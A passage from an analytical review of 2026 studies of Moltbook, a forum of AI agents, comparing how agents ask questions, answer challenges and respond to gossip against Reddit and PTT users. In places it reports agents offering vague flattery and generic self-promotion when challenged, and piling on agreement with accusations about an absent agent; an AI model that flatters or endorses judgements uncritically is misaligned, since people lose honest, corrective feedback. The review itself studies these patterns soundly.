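Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for lasting effects directly, using data up to 8 February. Each time an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's previous 20 posts and its next 20. If agents absorb what they respond to, their later posts should be more similar to it than their earlier ones. To allow for changes in what the whole site was discussing, they made the same comparison with random same-day posts that the agent hadn't commented on.

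The average change was close to zero, and the results for real and random posts largely overlapped. Votes had no visible effect either. Agents' next ten posts moved no closer to their recent high-scoring posts, and no further from their low-scoring ones, than when the researchers shuffled the scores. Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence".

That is good evidence against a general tendency for agents to adopt the subjects they comment on, but weaker evidence against occasional uptake. Suppose an agent reads a post about backups and writes one later post that builds on it, with a similarity 0.4 higher than usual. Averaged over 20 posts, the increase is only 0.02, which would be hard to see in Li, Li and Zhou's distributions. A full comparison also requires 40 posts from one agent in less than two weeks, so the test mostly describes prolific accounts, which may be the least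 likely to respond to anyone.

They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts. This suggests that agents had few shared points of reference, but too many posts went unanswered to tell much about what individual agents remembered.

Li, Li and Zhou did not find convergence, though a longer study might have. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 submolts over 100 days to early May. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in eight, while the vocabularies of different submolts grew further apart. Agents that stayed for a long time did not become more alike, so these changes are not evidence that members learned how their community talks, although they could easily be read that way on a human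 forum. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the submolt they joined, and agents whose posts were typical of it remained active longer.

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities become distinctive because different agents join them, rather than because agents adapt to them. Their evidence counts against gradual adaptation but can't exclude immediate uptake, because an agent may load a submolt's recent posts just before writing its own first one. Some of the resemblance between a first post and its submolt is also trivial, since a first post in a cryptocurrency forum will usually be about cryptocurrency.

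Another way to look for uptake is to track new words. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of "crustafarian", a name for followers of a religion that agents founded on Moltbook. More than 500 agents used the word across over 80 submolts. Because it emerged on the site, most of them probably picked it up there. Comparing a comment only with its post could easily miss this kind of uptake.

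The same study suggests that word meanings on Moltbook are less stable than the vocabulary itself. Lin and colleagues tracked how the words appearing near each word changed from week to week over eight weeks, and found about twice as much change on Moltbook as on Reddit. Moltbook also showed more change than Reddit when they shuffled the texts between weeks, so part of the difference reflects more varied usage at any given time.

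Lin and colleagues also tested whether words that shifted a lot in one week tended to do so again the next, which they treat as a sign of collective memory. The effect was not statistically significant on Moltbook, but it was in the first eight weeks of a new Reddit forum. They infer that Moltbook being new doesn't explain the result. But the correlation for the new Reddit forum was 0.082, lower than the 0.17 to 0.19 they report for agent platforms, so this comparison is no evidence that Moltbook had less memory than a human forum of the same age.

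## What follows a question, an evaluation or a challenge?

Many posts call for no particular response, so a comment that ignores its post isn't necessarily a failure. But a question calls for an answer, a challenge calls for a defence or a correction, and an evaluation invites agreement or disagreement. Studies of what follows these actions are the closest that large-scale research on agent forums gets to conversation analysis. On Moltbook in early 2026, agents asked few questions, and challenges to their comments almost never got a reply. When an agent judged someone who wasn't in the thread, the agents who responded mostly agreed.

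### Questions

In the first eleven days of their data, Chen and colleagues found 8.9 statements for every question among Moltbook's posts. The ratio rose to 9.4 over the next three days and 9.7 in the week after that. They call this a "broadcasting inversion", because they expected questions to drive a learning community.

A post counted as a question if its title contained a question mark. In a hand-coded sample of 220 posts, 94 per cent of those with a question mark in the title were questions, and the test identified 87 per cent of all questions. The test therefore slightly undercounts questions, and correcting for both errors lowers the first ratio from 8.9 to about 8.1.

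Chen and colleagues suggest that agents asked questions less often as questions drew fewer responses. But the share of questions fell only from 10.2 to 9.3 per cent, while the number of authors fell from 32,644 to 6,926, so a change in who was posting could explain the drop. The site-wide ratio also averages over large differences between submolts. In their study of peer learning, which covers fewer posts, Chen and colleagues counted 31.3 per cent of posts in the philosophy submolt as questions, against 7.4 per cent in general and 4.0 per cent in introductions.

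Questions drew more comments on average than statements, 41.1 against 30.7 in the first period and 2.1 against 1.7 in the last. Chen and colleagues interpret this as unmet demand for questions. However, a few posts with enormous comment counts, such as a security warning with 112,796, can shift these averages substantially. A single question with 100,000 comments would have added more than five to the average for the first period's 18,705 questions, which is half of the difference. In the peer-learning study, statements drew more comments than questions, 59.8 against 48.4 on average, but the counts varied so much that chance could easily account for the difference.

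Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that anyone had answered, since the commenters may only have praised the question.

### Problems with a known answer

Researchers can check for answers by posting problems they have already solved. *Superminds Test* (2026) describes 103 mathematics posts of this kind in an agent community. To solve each problem, an agent had to combine information from several comments. No outside agent commented on 93 of the posts. The other ten received 17 comments, of which 12 attempted a solution and 11 were correct.

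A correct solution here is much better evidence of uptake than shared vocabulary, because an agent could hardly have reached it without using information from the earlier comments. The study concludes that the agents can combine information from others and that the main obstacle is getting them to engage at all. That is a reasonable interpretation of the agents' silence, but 11 correct comments are weak evidence that the agents can combine information. Those comments may have come from a few strong agents that chose problems they could solve.

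The lack of replies to problems also needs comparing with replies to ordinary posts. On Moltbook, the median post had received no comments by mid-February, according to Chen and colleagues. If ordinary posts in the tested community got no more replies, agents weren't neglecting problems in particular.

A question could draw comments without getting an answer. *Superminds Test* also examined 111 comments in 35 threads about problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. It classed 76.5 per cent of the comments as superficial or irrelevant and found substantive reasoning in only 9 per cent. The problems are hard enough that many agents may have had nothing useful to offer, but those agents could also have chosen not to comment.

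### Agents that need the answer

Some agents do ask each other questions when the answers would help them. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of the same model the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test only a few inputs per function and then had to write code that predicted the output for new inputs. The agents knew they had a message board, but nobody told them to use it or told them that the other agents had the same functions.

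Three of the 13 models improved substantially when they had the board. The average score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. Sol and Astra agents asked for each other's observations and pooled them. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their remaining tests, and the record of tests shows that they complied. Once they had its results, they tested inputs that complemented them.

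Other models used the same board for announcements. Eichhorn and colleagues had a language model label what each part of a message did. In the messages from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, more than 90 per cent of the parts were assertions, and none asked for information or answered a request. When Fable agents could run 16 or 32 tests per function, they read none of each other's posts. The five agents could have helped each other, but their messages were close to parallel monologues.

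In another version of the experiment, the researchers removed the board and left a fictitious agent's request for data in a file in a shared folder. Of 150 agents running GPT-6 Luna, 149 came across the request and none wrote a message. When a message on Moltbook gets no reply, researchers usually can't tell whether the agent saw it, but here they knew that it had. Ignoring the request may still have been sensible. Some Fable agents noted in their reasoning that it was irrelevant to their task or possibly untrustworthy.

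### Challenges

Zhang and colleagues studied what happens after one agent challenges another's comment. They used Moltbook data from 28 January to 17 February and chose five submolts with enough nested replies to analyse. They excluded submolts in which five agents had written more than half of those replies, because the results would mainly describe those five. In the technology submolt, five agents had written 78.5 per cent. They then paired each remaining submolt with a Reddit community on a similar subject. The philosophy submolt, for example, was paired with Reddit's philosophy forum.

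The researchers searched nested comments for phrases that typically mark a challenge, such as "that's wrong", and then looked at what came below. The table gives averages over the five communities on each site.

| What happened after a challenge | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone replied to it | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| The challenged author commented somewhere below it | 1.2% | 40.9% |
| The exchange continued over several turns | 0.09% | 38.5% |
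| A repair phrase appeared somewhere below it | 0.35% | 12.6% |
| The challenged author replied directly with a repair phrase | 0.0% | 2.6% |

Reddit scored higher on every measure in every pair. The Moltbook figures rest on very few events. Authors returned after 1.2 per cent of about 1,000 challenges, which is only about a dozen cases. At Reddit's rate, there would have been about 400.

Agents might have answered in the wrong place, for example by attaching their reply to the post. Zhang and colleagues therefore also searched for repair phrases in anything the challenged author wrote in the thread over the next 24 hours. The average repair rate rose to 9.4 per cent on Reddit and only 0.5 per cent on Moltbook, so misplaced replies explain little of the difference.

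Agents might also make repairs in words that aren't on the phrase list. To test this, two language models read every Moltbook challenge and everything posted below it. GPT-5.4 found substantive repair after 2.4 per cent of the challenges and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 1.5 per cent. They found it 15 to 20 times as often on Reddit, at 47.4 and 22.2 per cent respectively.

A human annotator read 55 Moltbook challenges and found repair after four, or 7.3 per cent. That rate is higher than the models' overall rates mainly because the 55 came from a stricter search that picked out clearer challenges. On the same 55, GPT-5.4 found three repairs and Claude two. The human figure comes from only one annotator because Zhang and colleagues discarded a second annotator's labels after learning that this person had misunderstood the task.

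A bystander can make a repair without the challenged author replying, so Zhang and colleagues also made a stricter count. It included only cases in which the author came back, at least two comments followed the challenge, and the author's own contribution was a substantive repair. GPT-5.4 classified 34.4 per cent of the Reddit sample as meeting all three conditions, compared with four of Moltbook's 1,005 challenges (0.4 per cent).

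### How many of the challenges were real?

The phrase search was much less accurate on agents' writing. GPT-5.4 checked 50 detected challenges from each site and classified 66 per cent of those from Reddit as real challenges, but only 22 per cent of those from Moltbook. Most of the "challenges" that Moltbook's agents left unanswered may therefore not have been challenges.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate an ignored challenge with an example that may be one of these errors. One agent praises a post's claim that values must anchor intelligence. Another replies, "It implies three things for ethical AI development", and the first of these begins "Stop trying to compress values into clean rules". The search list includes "stop". In context, the reply seems to develop the first agent's point, and its opening sounds like the answer to a question about what the claim implies. If so, the first agent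 had no challenge to answer, and its silence was unremarkable.

Zhang and colleagues correct for these errors by dividing each follow-up rate by the share of detected challenges that were genuine. The correction raises Moltbook's rate from 1.8 to 8.4 per cent and Reddit's from 58.8 to 89.2 per cent, so the ratio of Reddit's rate to Moltbook's falls from about 33 to about 11.

The correction assumes that every reply followed a genuine challenge and that comments wrongly counted as challenges got none. This can't be right on Reddit, where ordinary comments often get replies too, so the corrected Reddit figure of 89.2 per cent is too high. Comparing the corrected Moltbook figure with the uncorrected Reddit figure gives the smallest plausible ratio, about seven. So the gap is large on any plausible estimate, but "33 times" is far more precise than the measurements justify.

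Accounting for these errors also shrinks the thousandfold gap noted earlier between this search and the classifier that Zerhoudi and colleagues used, which found almost no conflict on Moltbook. If 22 per cent of the challenges detected in the philosophy submolt were genuine, the gap is still about 250-fold.

### How much does a challenge add?

As a baseline for these rates, the paired comparison within Reddit threads matches each challenge with an ordinary comment at a similar depth. The person being answered returned after 43.5 per cent of the challenges and 37.4 per cent of the ordinary comments. The exchange continued over several turns after 38.5 per cent of the challenges and 32.0 per cent of the ordinary comments.

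A challenge raised the chance of the author's return by only about six percentage points. Detection errors probably hide part of the effect. If a third of the detected challenges were ordinary comments, the true effect would be closer to nine points. Even so, most returns on Reddit seem to come from a general habit of continuing conversations, and only a small part from conditional relevance (the way a first action makes a response due).

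The 1.2 per cent on Moltbook is poor evidence that agents avoid criticism in particular, because Zhang and colleagues found that authors there almost never came back after ordinary replies either.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for lasting effects of challenges by comparing how authors wrote before and after their first one. On Reddit, challenged authors began to hedge more, using words such as "perhaps", and to write longer comments than similar authors who hadn't been challenged. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with an invented challenge date, the changes were larger on average, so the authors had probably been changing anyway. The same analysis of 234 Moltbook agents found no significant change, but with so few agents it would probably have missed effects as small as those on Reddit.

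### Authors who came back

Zhang and colleagues argue that Moltbook's agents can repair but don't return to do so. They examined this most closely in 100 challenges found with the stricter search. Nine of those challenges had comments below them, and in eight of the nine the challenged author had come back.

Both language models labeled four of those eight cases as substantive repairs by the author. In one, the author supplied evidence and clarified where a claim came from. In two others, the author conceded a point and reframed the original argument. In a fifth case, the author mildly restated the claim, and only one model labeled this a repair. Of the remaining three authors, one joked about a Unix error, one combined generic praise with self-promotion, and one offered vague flattery.

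About half of the returning authors dealt with the criticism. This shows that some agents on the site could do so, but not that the absent ones would have, because an agent whose owner has set it up to check for replies may also run on a better model or have better instructions. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger support for the argument with a controlled probe that varied whether models could see a challenge, which is evidence about how much of the deficit the platform explains.

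The nine cases also don't fit the main results well. Only 231 challenges on Moltbook passed the stricter search, and the reported follow-up rate of 1.5 per cent would mean three or four cases, not nine. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the sample of 100 is typical, authors returned after about 8 per cent of clear challenges. That is far below the 44.5 per cent on Reddit under the same search, but several times the headline figure.

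### Evaluations

When an agent judges something, others can agree or disagree. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) studied judgements about a person or agent absent from the thread, which is roughly what people mean by gossip. They compared Moltbook's first seven weeks with six boards on PTT, a large Mandarin-language bulletin-board site in Taiwan.

A language model found gossip in 2.5 per cent of 1,500 randomly chosen Moltbook posts, compared with 35.4 per cent on PTT. Much of the difference arises because more than half of the Moltbook sample was automated cryptocurrency traffic and much of the gossip on PTT was about celebrities and politicians. Without the automated posts and the gossip about human celebrities, Moltbook's rate rises to 5.3 per cent and PTT's falls to 13.8 per cent.

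Hua and colleagues then examined the replies to Moltbook gossip posts, which they found through both random sampling and keyword searches. A language model coded up to 15 comments in each thread according to whether they supported the original judgement, challenged it, added something neutral or asked for more gossip. "Challenge" means something different here than in Zhang and colleagues' study, because it includes defending the person under discussion and doesn't require disputing another comment.

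Nearly half of the coded Moltbook comments were spam, advertisements, deleted comments or other off-topic material, compared with 5 per cent on PTT. Discarding these left 61 Moltbook threads and 169 PTT threads with at least one usable reply.

| Response to the judgement | Moltbook | PTT |
|---|---|---|
| The first reply agreed | 73.8% | 55.0% |
| The first reply was a challenge | 6.6% | 26.0% |
| The thread contained at least one challenge | 21.3% | 65.1% |
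| Nobody challenged the judgement after the first agreement | 83.6% | 44.7% |

Agreement was the most common first reply on both sites, as one would expect from Pomerantz's work on conversation, but the sites differed in what came next. In one Moltbook thread, an agent dismissed another agent's fluent explanations of itself as "evidence of accommodation". None of the fourteen comments that followed disputed this verdict, and most added another accusation. One commenter took the fluency itself as a sign of stagnation.

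In a PTT thread about a mother who had claimed more than NT$1.4 million from six insurers for one caesarean, the first few replies condemned her too. The fifth suggested, perhaps ironically, that she was helping the country because its birth rate is so low. The remaining coded comments alternated between mockery and ironic defence.

### How firm is the difference?

The agent threads were much shorter, averaging about four usable replies compared with more than twelve on PTT, so there were fewer chances for anyone to disagree. If one agent agrees and nobody else writes, the thread still counts as one where agreement went unchallenged. Eighteen of the 61 agent threads had only one usable reply.

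Hua and colleagues tried to rule this out by cutting every thread after a fixed number of replies. When they kept only the first three replies, 14.8 per cent of agent threads and 40.2 per cent of PTT threads contained a challenge. With five, the figures were 19.7 and 49.1 per cent. Cutting threads at five replies doesn't change a thread that has only two, so the method does not hold length constant, although they write that it does. Only 27 of the 61 agent threads had at least four replies.

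Their figures allow a rough correction for thread length. If PTT's threads had been as short as the agents', about 40 per cent of them would have contained a challenge, instead of 65.1 per cent. Thread length therefore explains somewhat more than half of the gap between PTT's 65.1 per cent and the agents' 21.3 per cent. After the correction, PTT's rate is still about twice the agents'.

Comparing only the first replies avoids the problem of length but depends heavily on the coding of individual comments, the weakest part of the study. Two people recoded 80 comments as a check. They agreed with 70 and 73 per cent of the language model's "challenge" labels on Moltbook but only 25 and 42 per cent of those on PTT, so the model's coding probably overstates how much people on PTT disagreed.

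In the original coding, challenges made up 26.2 per cent of relevant comments on PTT and 10.0 per cent on Moltbook, a ratio of 2.6. When Hua and colleagues adjusted for errors in that coding, the ratio fell to between 1.0 and 2.4, depending on whose labels they used, and equal rates remained possible under every estimate. They therefore treat the result for individual comments as unconfirmed.

They rely instead on the result for whole threads, which is more stable because a thread with several challenges still counts if one turns out to be an error. The original ratio was 3.1, and it stayed between 1.5 and 3.6 after the adjustments. But most of the uncertainty ranges they report for it also include 1, which would mean no difference. The human check of PTT's challenges covered only 12 comments from six threads. The agents probably disagreed less than the people on PTT, but the size of the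 difference is very uncertain.

The judgements themselves also differed. The relationships board, which supplied half of the coded PTT threads, doesn't explain the result, because challenges were slightly more common on the other boards. The evidence offered may matter more. Agents backed their judgements of other agents with a quotation, log or other document in 36.8 per cent of cases. People judging partners, friends and colleagues did so in 8.7 per cent of cases and more often described what they had seen themselves. A quoted log may be harder to dispute than one side of a quarrel, in which case some of the agents' agreement was reasonable.

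### Silence and agreement

The studies of challenges and gossip found different failures. A challenged agent on Moltbook usually wrote nothing more in the exchange. Agents that responded to gossip wrote something relevant but seldom questioned the judgement in it. Of the 85 agent threads that actually contained gossip, 24 had no usable reply, 48 had replies but no challenge, and 13 had at least one challenge.

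Silence is hard to interpret because an agent that doesn't reply may never have loaded the message. An agent that writes a relevant agreement must have loaded at least part of what it agrees with. Bringing agents back to their threads might therefore reduce silence, but it would do little to reduce agreement and could increase it.

Agreement isn't always a failure either. The agent that drew fourteen unfavourable comments may have deserved them. To find out whether agents agree too readily, researchers would need judgements known to be false, just as *Superminds Test* used problems with known solutions. If agents endorsed false accusations about as often as true ones, their agreement would be no evidence that an accusation was right.

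Each study's method also misses the failure that the other one detects. Zhang and colleagues start from challenges, so they would have nothing to count in a forum where nobody objected. Hua and colleagues' main comparison leaves out threads without a usable reply, so a forum could look open to disagreement even if it ignored most posts. Simple reply counts can also miss uncorrected errors. If every judgement on Moltbook had drawn ten agreements, the reply rate would have been high, but a false accusation would still have gone uncorrected.

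## How do human forums score on the same measures?

Human forums score well above Moltbook on most measures of reply structure. When researchers ran the same code on both, 48 to 76 per cent of comments in five Reddit communities were nested replies, compared with 4 to 8 per cent on Moltbook. But many statements that agents engage "weakly" compare them with human figures from other papers, and some of those figures measure something else. Human forums also vary widely, and some would score poorly on the same measures.

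### Borrowed benchmarks

Zerhoudi and colleagues compare Moltbook's reply reciprocity of 3.3 per cent with "22-60%" on human platforms. The 22 per cent comes from a 2010 study of Twitter by Haewoon Kwak and colleagues, and is the share of linked pairs of accounts that followed each other. Accounts can follow each other without ever exchanging replies, or reply to each other every day without following each other. Agents on Moltbook can also follow one another, so the fair comparison would be mutual following among agents. The denominators also differ. Counted by pairs, as in the Twitter study, Moltbook's reply reciprocity is 1.7 per cent.

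The upper part of the range, 30 to 60 per cent, is harder to interpret. Zerhoudi and colleagues credit it to a 2018 paper by Kumar and others, but they apply it to Reddit in one place and to human online communities in general in another. They don't explain how reciprocity was counted or give the denominator, so the range is of little use.

They also write that original posters take part in 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads on Reddit, against 8.6 per cent on Moltbook. For the Reddit figure, they cite the paper that introduced Pushshift, a large archive of Reddit posts and comments. A paper describing an archive is an unusual source for such a figure, though anyone with the archive could check it. If the figure is right, original posters on Reddit don't return to most of their threads either.

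Other benchmarks compare ordinary Moltbook threads with successful human ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast the median Moltbook thread, which has two commenters, with "popular" Reddit threads that have dozens or hundreds. Holtz cites a finding that Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of 10 or more "when conversations develop", which excludes threads where none developed. In Eziz's Reddit sample, threads with at least one comment averaged about nine comments and a maximum depth of only 2.17.

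Figures taken from other sources can also be too low. Chen and colleagues cite a nesting rate of 30 to 50 per cent for Reddit, lower than most of the rates researchers have since measured there.

### Four measured baselines

A better baseline applies the same definitions to human and agent comments. The table describes four of these.

| Human baseline | What it holds roughly constant | What it leaves open |
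|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: five Reddit communities, 2018–2021 | Topic and reply format, with little risk of machine-written text | The communities were years old, and for four of them the data stop in 2018 or 2019. |
| Zhang and colleagues: the same communities' first six months | Topic, reply format and, loosely, the age of the community | New communities opened on a site that already had users. |
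| Eziz: six technical Reddit communities, early 2026 | The week and the reply format | Most of Moltbook isn't technical, and some Reddit comments from 2026 may be machine-written. |
| Hua and colleagues: six boards on PTT, 2004–2024 | A public forum where people use pseudonyms and reply in their own time | Language, period and site design all differ. |

All four compare people on one site with agents on another, so none can separate the effect of the participants from the effect of the platform.

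### Reddit, old and new

The table gives nesting rates for the five pairs of communities that Zhang and colleagues studied.

| Reddit community (Moltbook partner) | Reddit, 2018–2021 | Reddit, first six months | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| philosophy (philosophy) | 75.6% | 70.3% | 6.9% |
| Showerthoughts (ponderings) | 48.1% | 49.6% | 5.1% |
| todayilearned (todayilearned) | 75.8% | 48.7% | 4.4% |
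| science (ai) | 71.4% | 47.9% | 7.7% |
| buildapc (builds) | 60.8% | 65.2% | 7.8% |

The lowest Reddit figure is about six times the highest Moltbook figure. Some of the pairs are only loosely matched, since a forum about AI differs a lot from one about science, but dropping any one pair still leaves an average gap of at least 57 percentage points.

Moltbook's threads are long enough to allow a higher rate of nested comments, since only the first comment under a post has to be top-level. The philosophy submolt had 22,009 comments on 5,485 posts, so at least 75 per cent of its comments could have been nested. The equivalent figure for the other four submolts is above 70 per cent.

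A community's age explains a little of the gap. The Reddit communities had an average nesting rate of 56.3 per cent in their first six months and 66.3 per cent in the later period. Challenged authors came back about as often in both periods.

A new Reddit community is an imperfect stand-in for a new site because its first members could arrive from elsewhere on Reddit, already used to answering each other's comments. Six months is also much longer than the three weeks of Moltbook data. Zhang and colleagues also tried three months, but two of the five communities then had too little data for stable estimates.

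### The same week on both sites

Eziz collected 9,878 comments from six Reddit communities, including r/Python and r/MachineLearning, between 31 January and 4 February 2026. Of these, 36.2 per cent got a direct reply, compared with 9.6 per cent on Moltbook. The median reply took 39 minutes on Reddit and less than five seconds on Moltbook. The five-day collection missed some late replies, most of which would have been on Reddit, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.

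The gap in reply rates is even larger when the forums cover similar subjects. Only 1.7 per cent of comments in Moltbook's technical submolts got a reply, so technical Reddit comments were about 20 times as likely to get one, rather than four times.

Eziz also matched individual threads by topic, hour of posting and number of comments in the first half hour. This produced 813 pairs, covering 2.3 per cent of Moltbook's threads. In these pairs, only 22 of 1,841 Moltbook comments (1.2 per cent) got a reply, compared with 36.1 per cent of Reddit comments. Twenty-two replies are too few to say much about how quickly agents answer, but the difference in reply rates is clear.

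The matched figures for thread depth are less convincing. Half of Moltbook's threads were over within two and a half minutes, so a thread with five comments after half an hour had probably finished, while a Reddit thread with five might have been just starting. The matched Reddit threads ended up with 7.7 more comments on average, which probably explains part of the 1.19-level difference in maximum depth.

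Re-entry, the share of comments by someone who had already commented in the thread, was only four percentage points lower on Moltbook in the matched threads. Eziz warns that comparing different threads might reverse this difference. Similar scores may not reflect similar behaviour, since repeated advertisements also raise re-entry.

Eziz gives no reciprocity figure for the Reddit sample. That leaves Moltbook's 1.0 per cent without a human counterpart measured in the same way.

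### A forum that isn't like Reddit

Hua and colleagues chose PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, for comparison because Moltbook copies Reddit's template. They argue that a comparison with Reddit would make it hard to separate differences between the speakers from the effects of copying that template.

PTT's different design makes it a good comparison when looking for similarities, because a shared template can't explain any similarity between agents and people there. But the main result is that people on PTT challenged each other's judgements more often than agents did. To explain a difference like this, a researcher would normally want both groups to use sites with the same design.

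PTT's design may encourage disagreement. Each comment there carries a "push", "boo" or neutral tag. Hua and colleagues hid these tags and had a language model code the comments again. It classed 52 per cent of the boos as challenges, compared with 21 per cent of the pushes. Some people may object more readily when the site offers them a boo button. The sampling rules also favoured PTT, because its threads needed at least three comments to qualify and Moltbook's needed only one.

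The choice of human boards also affects the comparison. Gossip made up 13.6 per cent of posts on one PTT board and 76.2 per cent on another. With gossip about human celebrities excluded, the rate on the basketball board was 1.4 per cent, below the 5.3 per cent on Moltbook without its automated posts. A researcher who used only that board would conclude that agents gossip more than people, although the exclusion removes gossip about basketball players and keeps gossip about famous agents.

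### People who get no answer

Many human comments go unanswered as well. In Eziz's Reddit sample, nearly two-thirds of comments got no direct reply, and 38 per cent of posts had no comments in the data. In the older Reddit data that Zhang and colleagues used, people who received an ordinary reply returned to the exchange only 37 per cent of the time.

People did worse in a small forum set up for an experiment. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 marketing students discuss Thanksgiving over four days in November 2026. In the three threads without AI, 63 per cent of those who posted got no reply. These students wrote about two comments each and averaged 0.48 replies to one another, so only about 24 per cent of comments were replies to another student. That is half the nesting rate of the least nested Reddit community in 2018–2021. At least 76 per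 cent of comments therefore got no reply from another student, which is roughly midway between Eziz's figures for Reddit (64 per cent) and Moltbook (90 per cent).

The students were a little like agents on a scheduled visit, since they had to post at least one comment to earn course credit and could leave after six minutes. In the threads without AI, nobody received a reply within five minutes, and people whose replies came later had usually left. In threads where an AI agent had a chance to respond after every two human comments, the share of students who got no reply fell to between 21 and 27 per cent. These figures are rough, with one topic and three threads per condition, but they show that people can produce something close to parallel monologue when they post briefly and out of obligation.

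Some human sites would fail the nesting test. PTT shows the comments on a post as a single list, with no links between them, so its nesting rate would be zero. Yet its users did respond to each other, since nearly two-thirds of the threads that Hua and colleagues coded contained a challenge. A page of customer reviews would also score close to zero, but few people would expect a conversation there.

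The subject of discussion affects the scores too. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2010) studied Slashdot, a technology news site, and found that political discussions drew more participants and had more levels of nested replies than discussions of other subjects. Moltbook would therefore look worse beside a political forum than beside a hobby forum.

A forum also doesn't need much disagreement to count as interactive. In *Networked Interactivity* (1997), Sheizaf Rafaeli and Fay Sudweeks applied Rafaeli's standard to messages from early online discussion groups. Fully interactive messages, which take account of how earlier messages related to one another, tended more toward agreement than other messages and contained more humour and personal disclosure. A forum full of friendly agreement could therefore score well on this measure, as long as people were agreeing with something specific.

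### People, personas and Moltbook

Chakraborty and colleagues also compared human discussions with two kinds of AI discussion. They took 120 Reddit threads from a collection that predates ChatGPT and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write new comments for each. In one version, every simulated commenter had a persona with an age group, a gender, a writing style and sample comments from real Reddit users. The researchers then added 485 Moltbook threads on the same four broad subjects.

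| Average | Human Reddit | Persona AI | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 34 | 36 | 68 |
| Sentiment (higher is more positive) | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Toxicity (higher is more hostile) | 0.108 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Similarity between comments in a thread | 0.225 | 0.458 | 0.321 |

None of these measures records who answered whom. The Moltbook comments were the most positive and the least hostile, which fits agents' tendency to agree, but a comment can be polite without responding to anything.

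The last row gives the average embedding similarity between the first 15 comments in a thread. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret low similarity as a wide range of ideas. By that standard, Moltbook is less varied than human Reddit but more varied than the simulation in all four subject areas. They suggest that Moltbook is more varied than the simulation because its agents run on different models and its communities form around the agents' own interests.

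Irrelevant comments could also explain some of that variety. Fifteen advertisements for different products would have low similarity, and so would fifteen comments that each changed the subject. Spam and off-topic comments are common on Moltbook, whereas every agent in the simulation read the whole thread before writing. Low similarity can therefore occur with or without a lively discussion.

The comparison with people is also inexact. The researchers did not match individual posts, and the Reddit threads all had at least 50 comments, while the Moltbook threads averaged 26. Moltbook's comments were twice as long as the human ones, which may have raised their similarity. Length can't explain the high similarity in the persona simulation, though, because those comments were about as long as the human ones.

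Another of their tests, which is closer to a measure of uptake, compared the topics of the persona agents' comments with those of real comments the agents had not seen. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of topics) to 1 (no overlap), the distance was 0.04 for real comments from the same thread and 0.23 for those from other threads on the same broad subject. So the agents were responding to the particular thread, not just its general subject. But a comment can match a thread's topics without answering anyone in it, so this result isn't evidence of exchange.

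## Do low scores describe the agents or the platform?

Moltbook's low scores reflect both the agents and the platform, and nobody has yet separated their effects. Missing data and spam lowered some scores, but they can't explain why comments on Moltbook answer other comments less often than on Reddit. Authors seldom came back, perhaps partly because the checklist in the platform's instructions had no step for reading replies for the first month. When researchers showed language models a challenge directly, the models often responded with phrases typical of repair. This is evidence that models can respond to criticism, but it doesn't explain why agents on Moltbook so rarely did.

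### Missing comments

Researchers collected Moltbook's comments through its API, the interface that programs use to request data. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) explains that the API returned only about 100 comments per request, so the data contain just a sample of the longest threads. Ayan collected 11.2 million comments, or 78.8 per cent of the 14.3 million that the platform reported by late March. Chen and colleagues collected 1.55 million, or about 13 per cent of the more than 12 million reported at the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that their main crawl missed some nested comments, so they collected 7,243 busy threads again at full depth. Even then, they retrieved only 25,786 of the 99,463 comments listed for one post.

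These gaps would exaggerate flatness if the missing comments were mostly nested replies. In Ayan's data, 6.6 per cent of comments were nested. If every one of the roughly 3 million missing comments were also nested, the rate would be

(0.066 × 11.25 million + 3.03 million) ÷ 14.28 million ≈ 26 per cent

That is still a little over half the rate in the least nested of the five Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues studied. The true figure is probably much lower, because the missing comments come mostly from very large threads, which Ayan found were full of short, formulaic replies from a few bots. The same calculation for Chen and colleagues' data gives an upper limit of 88 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. Their finding that 93 per cent of comments were top-level is credible mainly because more complete crawls produced nearly the same figure.

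A crawl could also collect a nested reply but lose the link to the comment it answers. Zhang and colleagues checked for this because the field for the parent comment was empty in about 94 per cent of their comments. Nearly all of these were also marked as top-level in a separate depth field, and in the API an empty parent field means a direct reply to the post. Lost links are therefore unlikely, but this check can't detect comments that the crawl never collected.

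Missing data can't easily explain why challenged authors so rarely return, either. The Moltbook crawl would have had to miss about 97 of every 100 returns for these authors to have come back as often as authors on Reddit.

Reciprocity is more vulnerable, because a mutual tie requires two comments and a crawl can miss either. If a crawl captures a share c of comments at random, and each agent has commented on the other's posts only once, then

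measured reciprocity ≈ true reciprocity × c

Correcting for incomplete coverage would raise Ayan's reciprocity figure only from 2.69 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. But with 13 per cent coverage, a true reciprocity of 20 per cent would appear as 2.6 per cent. Reciprocity figures from sparse crawls therefore can't be compared with figures from nearly complete ones.

Some differences between crawls remain unexplained. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a median wait of 55 seconds for a post's first comment, while Ayan reports 18.5 minutes for a period that includes theirs. The limit of 100 comments can't easily explain this, since most threads are far shorter. Until someone explains the difference, conclusions based on reply speed are less secure than conclusions about nesting.

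### Token minting and floods of comments

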